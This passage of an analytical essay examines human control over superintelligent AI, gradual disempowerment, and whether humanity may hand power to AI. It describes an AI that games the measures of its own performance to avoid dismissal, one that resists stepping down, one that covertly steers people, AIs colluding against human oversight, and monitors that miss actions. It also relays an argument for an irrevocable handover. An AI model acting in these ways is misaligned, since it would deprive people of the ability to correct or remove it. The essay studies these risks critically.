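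Nesov offers a different defence in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*. He argues that a superintelligence could run the world without taking our decisions from us, just as the laws of physics govern everything we do and we still make our own decisions. Our choices would need to come from us and not from its manipulation. This is a fair point about individual choices, but a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could change how it treats us. People can also run their own lives, as they do under the Benevolent Dictator, while having no say in where civilisation is going.

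### Should we wish that God did not exist?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. The argument is that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, so we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist. God is at least as powerful as any AI, and we couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If the argument works, we should also wish that God did not exist, which many people, including some atheists, would find hard to accept.

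God's perfect goodness doesn't save the argument, because Sparrow has already said that benevolence doesn't prevent domination. Luck finds no other difference between God and the AI that would save it, so he rejects the argument's first premise, that we should want to be completely free.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, luxury corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack. The second AI dominates humans, but its future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while leaving a good dominator able to step in for the right reasons. He compares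 the dominator's power to that of parents over their children, which is justified even though the children can't control it, but he doesn't claim that adults are relevantly like children.

This reply is often less comforting to supporters of AI rule than it sounds. Luck denies only that the loss of freedom would be bad if the right kind of agent dominated us, not that a friendly AI would dominate us. He ends by saying that he isn't particularly confident a friendly AI would be that kind of agent. He also says that developing one may well be very bad.

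Another difference is that God, in the conception Luck uses, is good by nature, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on engineers who might have made a mistake. Also, nobody has to decide whether to create God. Someone can be glad that a perfectly good God exists and still refuse to build a ruler whose goodness they can't verify.

Luck's alien example is a reason to worry about a strict Control commitment. The commitment requires that humans be able to choose their course, and they might choose an atrocity. Anyone who would want the AI to stop them has to treat control as one goal to weigh against others, or promise control only within moral limits. But if an AI enforces those limits and humans can't remove the AI, it ultimately decides what the limits are.

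### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Sparrow argues that we are at the mercy of any AI that could hurt us if it wanted to, even if it never will want to. But he accepts that human freedom might survive if engineers could build an AI that was incapable of wanting to act against us.

He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and suggests that a being with such fixed desires might not count as an agent. Luck gives a good answer to the suggestion about agency. Most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

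Sparrow's more serious worry is that fixing an AI's motives also fixes its idea of what our interests are. Suppose its designers in 2035 decide that human interests include safety from all dangerous sports. In 2135, nearly everyone would like to climb mountains again, but the AI's fixed motives keep it from letting them. The only will ruling these people is, in a sense, that of engineers who died long ago. The earlier scale includes a commitment to let every later generation change course, which rules out this future.

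The designers could instead make the AI unable to want anything except what living people want, even when they change their minds. That would be compatible with human control, but the AI would no longer hold the decisive power. It would serve people very capably, and what would matter is which people it served.

### An AI that humans can remove

It may seem easier for humans to let a superintelligence govern but keep the right to dismiss it. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a careful version of this, in which the AI has authority only over a limited domain, such as monitoring treaty compliance. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job.

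Even so, the arrangement fails four of Rost's six conditions for acceptable government. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, but the other two, including domination, need new political theory. A right to override the AI is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

Oversight of central banks is an example of that capacity. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than the bank does, but they can look at inflation, question the governor and appoint someone else. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, these checks would all fail together. It might be the only one able to tell whether its success was being measured well, and it could influence the results, so voters might never learn that they had a reason to dismiss it.

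The AI would also have to step down when told to. A superintelligence might do so because it values being correctable, because its design makes resistance impossible, or because it reasons that keeping human trust helps it govern well. Only a design that makes resistance impossible would satisfy Sparrow completely, because in the other cases the AI steps down only if it is willing to. Rost reports that nobody has demonstrated such a design for an AI this capable.

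That may be too strict a standard, though. Most armies could overthrow their own parliaments, and civilian control works largely because soldiers accept it, yet we don't usually say that such a parliament has no effective control. But a general who plans a coup has to persuade enough soldiers to take part, while a single AI only has to change its own mind. Rost notes that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, which would make human control more like civilian control of an army, unless they all agreed to ignore us.

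A Control commitment can permit an AI that governs a great deal, if humans could detect that it was governing badly, remove it even when it disagreed, and manage without it afterwards. An AI that humans can remove in this way doesn't hold the decisive power, so living under it isn't custodial survival.

### Protector God and Zookeeper

Two of Tegmark's scenarios show that feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control. The Protector God hides, so humans feel in charge, while the humans kept by the Zookeeper know they are captives. Either AI could do whatever it liked to humans, so on Pettit's definition both dominate them completely.

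Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" for domination, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks we would fail it with any superintelligence, because we would know that we lived only because it let us. But people under the Protector God would pass, because they wouldn't flatter or fear a ruler that many of them didn't believe in. The test works only if people have an accurate sense of where they stand with those who have power over them, and the Protector God works by preventing that.

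People whom an AI steers in secret have less control in one respect than the Zookeeper's captives. The captives can object, even if it does them no good, but people can't contest a decision if they don't know that anyone made it. Suppose a town votes to build a dam that would burst in forty years, and the AI secretly arranges for the engineers to find a fault in the rock. The town is better off, and its people believe they changed their own minds for good reasons. But the AI had the deciding influence, and the people don't know there is anything to object to.

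Most of us would still much rather live under the Protector God, which is good evidence that we care about more than control. If it only prevented disasters, some people would say it left human civilisation in human hands. But in Conn's summary, the AI *maximises* happiness within the limits of its disguise. Whether the dam is built then depends on what the AI thinks would make people happiest, and the vote is only one of the constraints it has to work around.

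### What each commitment permits

A commitment to the survival of the species permits survival in an AI's care, whether the AI seized power or people built it to be kind. A commitment to the people now alive also permits the AI built to be kind, but it permits a takeover only if the AI doesn't cut lives short on its way to power. Judging by Greenblatt's numbers, many takeovers probably would cut lives short.

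A Control commitment rules out custodial survival, however kind the AI is. The only promises of "control" that permit it are too weak to count as control, such as a promise that people will keep their legal rights or feel in charge.

A Flourishing commitment permits custodial survival if the AI gives people good lives, and it rules out the Zookeeper. Whether it permits the Protector God is disputed, because theories of wellbeing differ on whether a happy life can go well when it rests on such a large deception. Nesov's comfortable powerlessness satisfies the commitment if flourishing means that human lives go well, since a tiny part of the universe is more than enough for that. If flourishing means making the best of the whole future, as it does for MacAskill and Trammell, the answer depends on what the AI does with the rest of the universe.

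## Is control lost if AI displaces human influence gradually and nobody seizes power?

A Benevolent Dictator or a Zookeeper is an identifiable holder of power, but in the lending example nobody held that power. Each bank could stop its own system, but people couldn't change what all the systems did together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the same thing could happen to a whole society.

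Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without anyone seizing power. The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because institutions need them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and repeat them. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has to keep it reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative.

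The mechanism then runs as follows.

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgment.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, because those that refuse fall behind.
3. They need people less, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. People also lose bargaining power, since a strike matters little when machines do the work.
5. Having lost influence over one institution, people find it harder to defend their influence over the others.

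### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most of the economy is people making things for one another. A person can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want money, and that person has money to spend because someone else wants their work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could take over that other work as well. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than rivals that don't. Companies can copy an AI system but have to train each new employee, and they pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules only for employees. People who expect AI to do a job soon have less reason to spend years learning it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

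Culture depends on people too. Many harmful beliefs have spread, but those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what circulates, an idea could thrive without depending on the survival of human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is only weak evidence that culture could escape human control, because the harm was small and the persona spread mostly through people.

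States have historically needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could do the work, generate the revenue and staff the police.

The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of "token taxes" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have very little say in government, which makes those two countries better evidence about control. Norway is evidence on the other side, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Needing people's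 taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive, though Norway does still need Norwegians to run its hospitals, army and ministries.

### How a loss in one place speeds up losses elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which voters could restrain governments, and governments could restrain companies, can also spread the loss of human influence. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence the law and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI have similar reasons to do so.

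Attempts at repair can also move the problem elsewhere. If machines take most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect the culture, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would help with that, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to any preferences they had picked up from AI-made media. Some repairs might still work, but a policy that saves people's incomes may do nothing for their influence, or even reduce it.

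### Illustration: a state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 70 of them from taxes on wages. AI then replaces 90% of paid labour. If the remaining workers earn the same wages and pay the same tax as before, wage taxes bring in 70 × 0.1 = 7 units. A new tax on machines replaces the lost 63, and everyone who could vote before still can.

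| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 70 | 7 |
| Revenue from the tax on machines | 0 | 63 |
| Other revenue | 30 | 30 |
| Adult citizens who can vote | All | All |
| Extra tax if a training scheme raises wages by 4% | 2.8 | 0.28 |

Suppose the training scheme in the last row costs 2 units a year. Before AI, it earned the state a profit of 0.8, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for workers would have funded it. After AI, it loses 1.72. Spending those 2 units on power lines that raised machine-tax revenue by 4% would bring in 2.52, so the same minister now has a financial reason to spend on machines instead of people.

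The workers can still vote for the training scheme, and much of the argument depends on whether votes alone are enough. Pensioners are an encouraging case. They pay little tax on wages, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among working people who staff the tax offices, the army and the broadcasters, and who expect to grow old themselves. No country has ever had nearly everyone in the pensioners' position, so their success is limited evidence of what would happen if one did.

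The illustration also suggests a drawback to a token tax. The tax would fill the gap in the budget, but the government would then no longer need its workers' taxes. *Position* argues for passing such a tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. That is sensible, but an early tax protects people later only if they can still stop a government from spending the money on something else.

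### Which promises has this state broken?

A ban on AI takeover would not cover this case. Companies replaced workers to cut costs, parliament passed a tax to balance the budget, and the AI systems may have obeyed every instruction, so a court would have nobody to convict.

The state has also kept any promise of formal control, because parliament can still ban the machines and voters can still replace parliament. But a government that switched the machines off would immediately lose 63% of its revenue and perhaps most of its public services. People have lost effective control, as at the bank with no loan officers left.

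It is much harder to say when people lost control. Suppose AI takes over 3% of the original jobs each year for thirty years, so that wage-tax revenue falls by 2.1 units a year. The training scheme stops paying for itself in year 10, when that revenue reaches 49. A better scheme that raised wages by 10% for the same cost would pay for itself until year 24. Each public service loses its financial justification on a different date, and none of these dates marks the loss of control. Each substitution may be ordinary delegation that people could reverse, but eventually they can't reverse all of them together.

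A Control commitment still rules out this future, just as it rules out the world of AI lending. Chin and colleagues also liken the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe to loss of control, though Kulveit and colleagues don't. The commitment is hard to enforce without a date on which control is lost, because a government that breaks it over thirty years can truthfully say each year that it changed very little.

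### Would governments be too short-sighted to stop it?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments would fail to stop the process because they attend to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would make this worse. Money and staff would go to whatever looked urgent, and the economists and analysts who could forecast slower problems would leave or move to emergency work. After enough crises, governments would lack the expertise to question what their AI systems recommended. In 2050, those systems might still be pursuing the values of 2026, even though the public had changed its mind, because people could no longer change the systems.

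Sahoo's evidence is a numerical simulation. In it, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures come from the model's equations and inputs, not from observing governments, so they show that the mechanism is coherent but not how likely it is. The simulation also can't establish Sahoo's claim that short-sightedness is the *primary* cause. A far-sighted government might see the danger and still automate its army for fear of its neighbours.

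Sahoo's remedies may be more useful than the forecast. They would give long-term institutions budgets that can't be diverted during crises, and require people to deliberate over some important decisions even where AI is faster, because the ability to deliberate weakens with disuse. Sahoo admits this would waste money, but it would also preserve the people a country would need if it wanted to take power back. Disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic way back remains, and Sienicki and Sienicki allow that gradual institutional change could be enough to remove that way back.

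### What could serve as a warning sign?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. They leave open where the tipping points are. Wages alone could be a misleading guide. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that waited for wages to fall could have very little time to respond.

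Labour statistics could also miss the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in real-world chatbot use, argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's editors come to accept nearly every change their AI suggests, and this makes the newspaper cheaper and more popular than its rivals. The statistics would show no lost jobs, but human judgment would have less influence on what people read.

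AI research is important here because it affects how fast AI replaces people in all other work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents AI's share of this work as one of three measurements for the public to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

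EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that the 26% describes how Anthropic divides and supervises its work and doesn't measure whether Claude is as good as human researchers. At the level just below full autonomy on the index, a person gives a broad instruction and monitors an AI that does most of the task. None of the work reached full autonomy. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and the figure covers only that company.

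It also doesn't show whether Anthropic could take the work back. A company whose AI led 80% of its research would have more effective control if its staff could take over all of that work within a month than a company whose AI led only 20%, but in areas nobody else understood.

The oversight figures have a similar limit. KSL reports that Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A billion actions a month is over 370 a second, too many for people to check, so machines must do most of the screening. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the screening misses actions it should block.

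Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Time is also short, since METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

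A more direct test of control is to try to take some of it back. Once a year, a government's staff could run a tax office or part of the power grid for a week without AI. The government could also track whether laws that AI-dependent companies oppose still pass and take effect. If the staff couldn't cope, or such laws stopped passing or taking effect, that would be a clear warning even if nobody could say when the problem began.

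### From lost influence to lost lives

Losing influence needn't make anyone poorer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative" disempowerment for cases where people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. They compare human culture in such a world to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. A Flourishing commitment permits this unless flourishing requires a share in self-government.

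"Absolute" disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If a household's income doubled while food prices rose tenfold, it could buy only a fifth as much food, even if GDP was soaring and entertainment was almost free. As people's share of spending shrank, companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. A government that didn't need its people would have little reason to intervene, and an automated police force could prevent a revolt. People could eventually die out without anyone intending it.

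Kulveit and colleagues say only that gradual displacement could plausibly lead to extinction. Andrew Critch, whom they quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He thinks the most likely route is an automated economy that can sustain itself without people. This is one researcher's estimate, far above the 0.38% chance superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100.

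The step from poverty to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. Feeding everyone would take a small share of a hugely productive economy, so people would starve only if every shareholder, official and AI system with any power declined to pay for it. A politician who promised food instead of more data centres ought to win by a landslide. For people to starve anyway, elections must have stopped making much difference, or competition must be so fierce that no country can spare the land to grow food. Either is possible, but both are further assumptions, and people could lose control even if neither held.

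### Could people own the machines?

If people owned the companies that owned the machines, the profits would go to people. Shareholders today often know little about what their companies are doing but still receive dividends.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Millidge (2025), who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose households own half of all wealth, and automated companies that in effect own themselves hold the rest. If households spend most of their returns, so that their wealth grows by 2% a year while total wealth grows by 10%, then after fifty years their share is

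0.5 × (1.02 ÷ 1.10)^50 ≈ 1.1%.

They are nearly three times as rich as when they started, and they own almost nothing of the economy around them.

The example of the aristocrats supports a claim about influence more than one about poverty, since they lost power without starving. The argument also assumes that companies can come to own themselves, which the law could forbid. Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting AI ownership of assets, but they expect such measures to be stopgaps, because the more wealth a society gives up by following a rule, the more people gain by evading it. Even if the owners kept control, they might be a small minority, because most people own little capital. That would satisfy only the weaker Control commitments, which don't require the people in charge to answer to everyone else.

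### Could people notice, and use AI to resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption and that people never challenge it. People have challenged useful technologies before, as when several countries gave up nuclear power.

Aligned AI might make resistance easier. It could warn people that they were losing influence, explain laws that had become too complicated, and help governments negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system isn't enough, because society can drift away from human interests even while every system does what its user asks. For example, a loyal AI adviser might correctly tell each company to automate because its rivals were about to. They also expect a country that holds back to fall behind those that don't.

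But Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of help, including better forecasting and bargaining tools, and AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests at a speed people can't match. This is probably the best answer to their argument. AI that could reliably verify compliance, for instance, might have saved the treaties in the lending example. Governments would have to set it up while they could still enforce a treaty, though, and people would need a way to tell when their delegates were representing them badly. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

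### Would a peaceful loss of influence be bad?

Under a cosmopolitan ethic, which gives no special weight to our own species, a gradual loss of human influence might not be bad. Many eighteenth-century aristocrats gained personally from industrialization even as their class lost power, and few people now wish they had stopped it. If some AIs deserve moral concern, humans might similarly share the future with them and be better off as individuals.

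Kulveit and colleagues don't answer this directly. They call a society "aligned" if it gives humans what they want, and they decline to argue about whether today's institutions are just. They say that a culture made mostly by AI is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer it if it became harmful. They also worry that the economy might end up serving goals that matter to no human.

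A cosmopolitan should share some of that worry. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who could enjoy what they gained. Gradual disempowerment might pass power to AIs with good lives, or to automated companies in which nobody experiences anything. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's phrase for a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness, a "Disneyland with no children". People could choose to share power with AIs after checking who would receive it, but in gradual disempowerment nobody makes that choice, and competition determines who or what takes our place.

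## May people committed to human control hand it over?

People could give up control on purpose, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody decides to. Suppose every country holds a referendum on whether a group of AI systems should make all major decisions about law, war and the economy, and 80% of voters agree. This would be a voluntary handover, a deliberate transfer of decision-making power to AI that humans cannot take back, so it could be the last important decision humans ever make. Humans are in charge when they make it, which suggests they are entitled to make it, but they have also promised that humans will stay in charge.

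Whether a Control commitment permits the handover depends on what it protects. If it protects humanity's right to choose, nobody may take control from humans, but humans may give it away, much as the owner of a house may sell it. If it requires that humans always have the deciding influence, people alive today may not give control away, just as trustees who have to keep a house in the family may not sell it.

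A promise that humans will *keep* the deciding influence fits more naturally with human control as a lasting condition. So does *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which holds that AI must remain under direct human control and obtain informed consent for important decisions. People can't keep consenting once they have given up the power to refuse. Chin and colleagues likewise list ways humanity's goal-setting could go wrong, including an ideology that persuades people to give it up to AIs. They mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI god.

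A right to hand over control is appealing because it would be odd to tell people they are in control and then forbid what nearly all of them want. A referendum would count as humanity's choice only if nearly everyone affected could vote, understood what they were giving up, could safely refuse, and hadn't been manipulated by the AIs or anyone else.

### Four ways to give power to AI

The simplest case is revocable delegation. For example, governments might let an AI run their electricity grids, while any parliament could end the arrangement by an ordinary vote. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such delegation can remain accountable if people have the information, competence, resources and authority to challenge decisions and to revise or end the arrangement. Both readings of the commitment permit revocable delegation, even if no person reviews most of what the AI does.

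The next case is a trial period with a working veto. The AI makes all major decisions for ten years, a human assembly can veto any of them, and the AI's authority lapses unless the assembly renews it. The Roman Republic did something similar in emergencies, when, as Rost describes, it could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and they could punish him for staying on. A superintelligence's advantage over humans might not be limited, and they might be unable to punish it for keeping power.

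Both readings permit the trial for as long as the veto works, but a veto can stop working without anyone abolishing it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Kokotajlo takes another example from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, which he leads. A human committee can still overrule a superintelligence, but whenever the committee objects, the AI patiently explains why it is wrong and the committee comes to agree, until eventually it stops objecting.

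A king with a vizier is still in control if the kingdom would change course when he changed his mind, but not if the vizier decides what he hears. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raises the same worry about a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings. Putting an expiry date on the AI's authority may not help either. An assembly that handed over power for ten years might renew the AI's authority because nobody could govern without it. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 forum post, points out that reviewing somebody else's plans is poor practice for making your own.

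In the third case, the transfer is irrevocable in law but reversible in practice. A treaty makes the AI's authority permanent, but people still run the power stations and data centres, and enough of them know how to govern. Laws meant to last for ever often don't. The Acts of Union of 1800 joined Ireland to Great Britain "for ever", and most of Ireland left in 1922. Humans have given up formal control here but kept effective control. The lasting condition permits this if it concerns only effective control, but not if it includes the legal right to overrule AI. The right to choose permits people to sign the treaty, although the treaty denies that right to everyone born later.

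The last case is a full voluntary handover, in which the AI controls the weapons, factories and data centres, and people couldn't take them back even if they all wanted to. The lasting condition rules this out. The right to choose permits it only if the right belongs to whoever is alive at the time. If every generation has the right, an irrevocable transfer would take it away from all later generations, so the handover is ruled out here too. Defenders of the handover have to explain why one generation may give up the right on behalf of later ones.

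The AIs might still give power back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests they could decide the handover had been a mistake, or find they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. The post therefore recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place. That is sensible, but if humans can regain power only with the AIs' agreement, they can't take it back themselves.

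### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery. He thinks we should generally let people make choices that affect only themselves, partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that what they chose is good for them, or at least bearable. But someone who sells themselves gives up all later choices. Staying a slave is no evidence that they want to be one, so this reason for leaving them alone no longer applies. Mill concludes that it "is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom".

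The same reasoning applies to humanity. A referendum in 2040 shows only what people wanted then. If AI still governs in 2070, that is some evidence that people are content, but only if they could have dismissed it at any time. This is a reason to keep the arrangement revocable even if the AI turns out to govern well.

The comparison with slavery is too harsh in one respect, because a slave's owner controls the slave's whole life, while people under a good AI might still choose their own work, homes and friends and lose only their share in government. Mill accepts that in ordinary life we constantly have to consent to some limits on our freedom.

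In another respect, the handover is worse than the slave contract. Someone who sells themselves gives up only their own freedom, but the 80% who voted for AI rule also gave up the other 20%'s share of control. Mill holds that people acting for someone else should not be free to do as they like on the pretext that the other person's affairs are their own. He also observes, early in the same book, that the "people" who exercise power are not always the people subject to it.

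Mill accepted absolute rule in some cases. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he excuses a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator uses the power to remove whatever keeps the nation from being free. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, explain that he also accepted some despotism as a transition, if the despot would prepare people for democracy. So Mill's argument permits a trial period under AI more readily than a permanent handover. But this exception is open to abuse, because the ruler usually decides when the people are ready. Mill himself used the exception to defend British rule in India.

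### People who aren't born yet

Most of the people a permanent handover would affect can't vote on it because they haven't been born. If it lasted a thousand years, about forty generations would live under one generation's decision. But unborn people can't consent to human rule either, and every generation inherits borders, debts and a climate it didn't choose.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, takes this reply further. Humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so leaving power with humans can bind the future too. On this view, keeping humans in power, when they might later pass it to AI, isn't obviously less risky than giving power to AI, which might later pass it to humans.

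That comparison assumes that power handed to AI could return to people. If it can't, people who hand over control couldn't undo that decision, while people who keep control could still hand it over later. The value of waiting depends on what they would learn and what could go wrong in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented figures, that permanent rule by a good AI is worth 1, permanent rule by a bad AI is worth 0 and human rule is worth 0.5. There is a 90% chance that the AI is good. Handing over now is worth 0.9. If ten more years of research would reveal which kind of AI it is, people could wait and keep control if it were bad. Ignoring any cost of the delay itself, that is worth

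0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

But human rule could end in a catastrophe worth 0 during those ten years. If the chance of that is r, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 0.95, which is more than 0.9 only if r is below about 5.3%. If the research would expose only half of the bad AIs, r has to be below about 2.7%. So someone who is 90% sure of the AI and thinks a world war or a rogue AI is fairly likely within ten years could reasonably prefer to hand over at once.

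A permanent ban on handover would also bind later generations, who might want to hand over control. But the ban would take away only that option, while a handover would leave them with no power to decide anything. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, and it would be strange to say that Germans don't govern themselves because of it.

### Mistakes about the AI's values

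*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models when someone should let an AI decide on their behalf. This depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which problems it can handle. If the AI's values match the person's, the person must totally trust its beliefs to be willing to delegate every decision. If the values differ at all, they must still match almost perfectly. An irrevocable handover should require at least as much, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

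It isn't enough for the AI to be honest and obedient. Kokotajlo compares humanity to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate who would never lie to the board and would always follow its orders might still take too many risks or lead the charity somewhere the board never meant it to go. The board could dismiss that executive, but humanity couldn't dismiss the AI after a full handover.

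Bentham's Bulldog would hand control only to AIs that had passed demanding tests. There would have to be strong evidence that they weren't scheming, and they would have to be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. They would also have to be willing to change their values in response to good arguments, so that they could correct their mistakes.

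This would help if the AI's values were slightly wrong and its reasoning about them was sound. But Bentham's Bulldog also expects the best future to look "bizarre and alien" to us. If so, we would find it very hard to tell an AI that had discovered a moral truth from one that had gone badly wrong. We couldn't tell from a good record at running companies alone, because that work rarely involves questions like how a galaxy should be used.

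### Is it ever rational to bind oneself?

People sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might want AIs to enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty. Neither government can trust the other to keep its word forever, but both might trust a suitably trained AI.

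Neither example requires an irrevocable handover. Ulysses expected his crew to untie him once the danger had passed. The treaty has to stop each country from leaving alone, but it could let them end the arrangement together. The AI could then prevent either government from cheating while humanity kept the power to change course.

The argument is stronger if the danger is that all of humanity will agree to do something terrible, as in Luck's example of humans who decide to attack every alien civilisation. A rule that humans could lift together would not prevent this. But the AI would need the power to overrule everyone for as long as the danger lasted, and the people under its power would have no way to show that the danger was over. A narrow ban on attacking others would be easier to justify than handing over all decisions.

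### What if AI would govern better?

Bentham's Bulldog's main argument is that AIs could become wiser, kinder and much faster than any human government. Letting people veto their decisions would then be like letting a chess beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves. Keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers would not be enough either, because people often ignore moral advice they find strange or inconvenient. For example, most people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

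The chess example assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, but much of politics is about which goals to pursue, and being better at achieving a goal doesn't show that the goal is right. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that there may be moral truths and that a superintelligence would be better than us at finding them. That may be right, but we would most need protection from the AI's mistakes in the same decisions where it most needs to overrule us.

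Mill rejects the claim that a good despot would be the best ruler. He argues that even if the despot were wise, well informed and of "superhuman mental activity", the people would suffer. Few of them would think about public affairs if their thoughts could make no difference, and they would stop caring about a country for which they had nothing to do. A good despot could be worse than a bad one in this way. Mill says mild rule under Augustus left Romans without the spirit to resist the cruelty of Tiberius.

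Some of this applies to AI better than the rest. An AI might rule for thousands of years without a bad successor like Tiberius, although a faulty update could have a similar effect. People who had no part in government might still put their energy into science, sport or their families. Mill's worry is more serious if a good life requires a share in self-government. Either way, it applies even to AI rule that people could end, if they never do.

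### Rost's six conditions

Rost sets out six conditions that any artificial agent with a role in government should meet, and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails even one. Rost applies them to an AI with limited powers that humans are entitled to revoke. The last column of the table shows how they apply to an irrevocable handover instead.

| Condition | What it requires | Can an irrevocable handover meet it? |
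|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A good justification for the AI's right to govern | Perhaps, if a fair vote or good results are enough |
| Accountability | The AI explains its actions, answers for them and faces consequences | No, because nobody can impose consequences |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct, restrict or shut down the AI | No |
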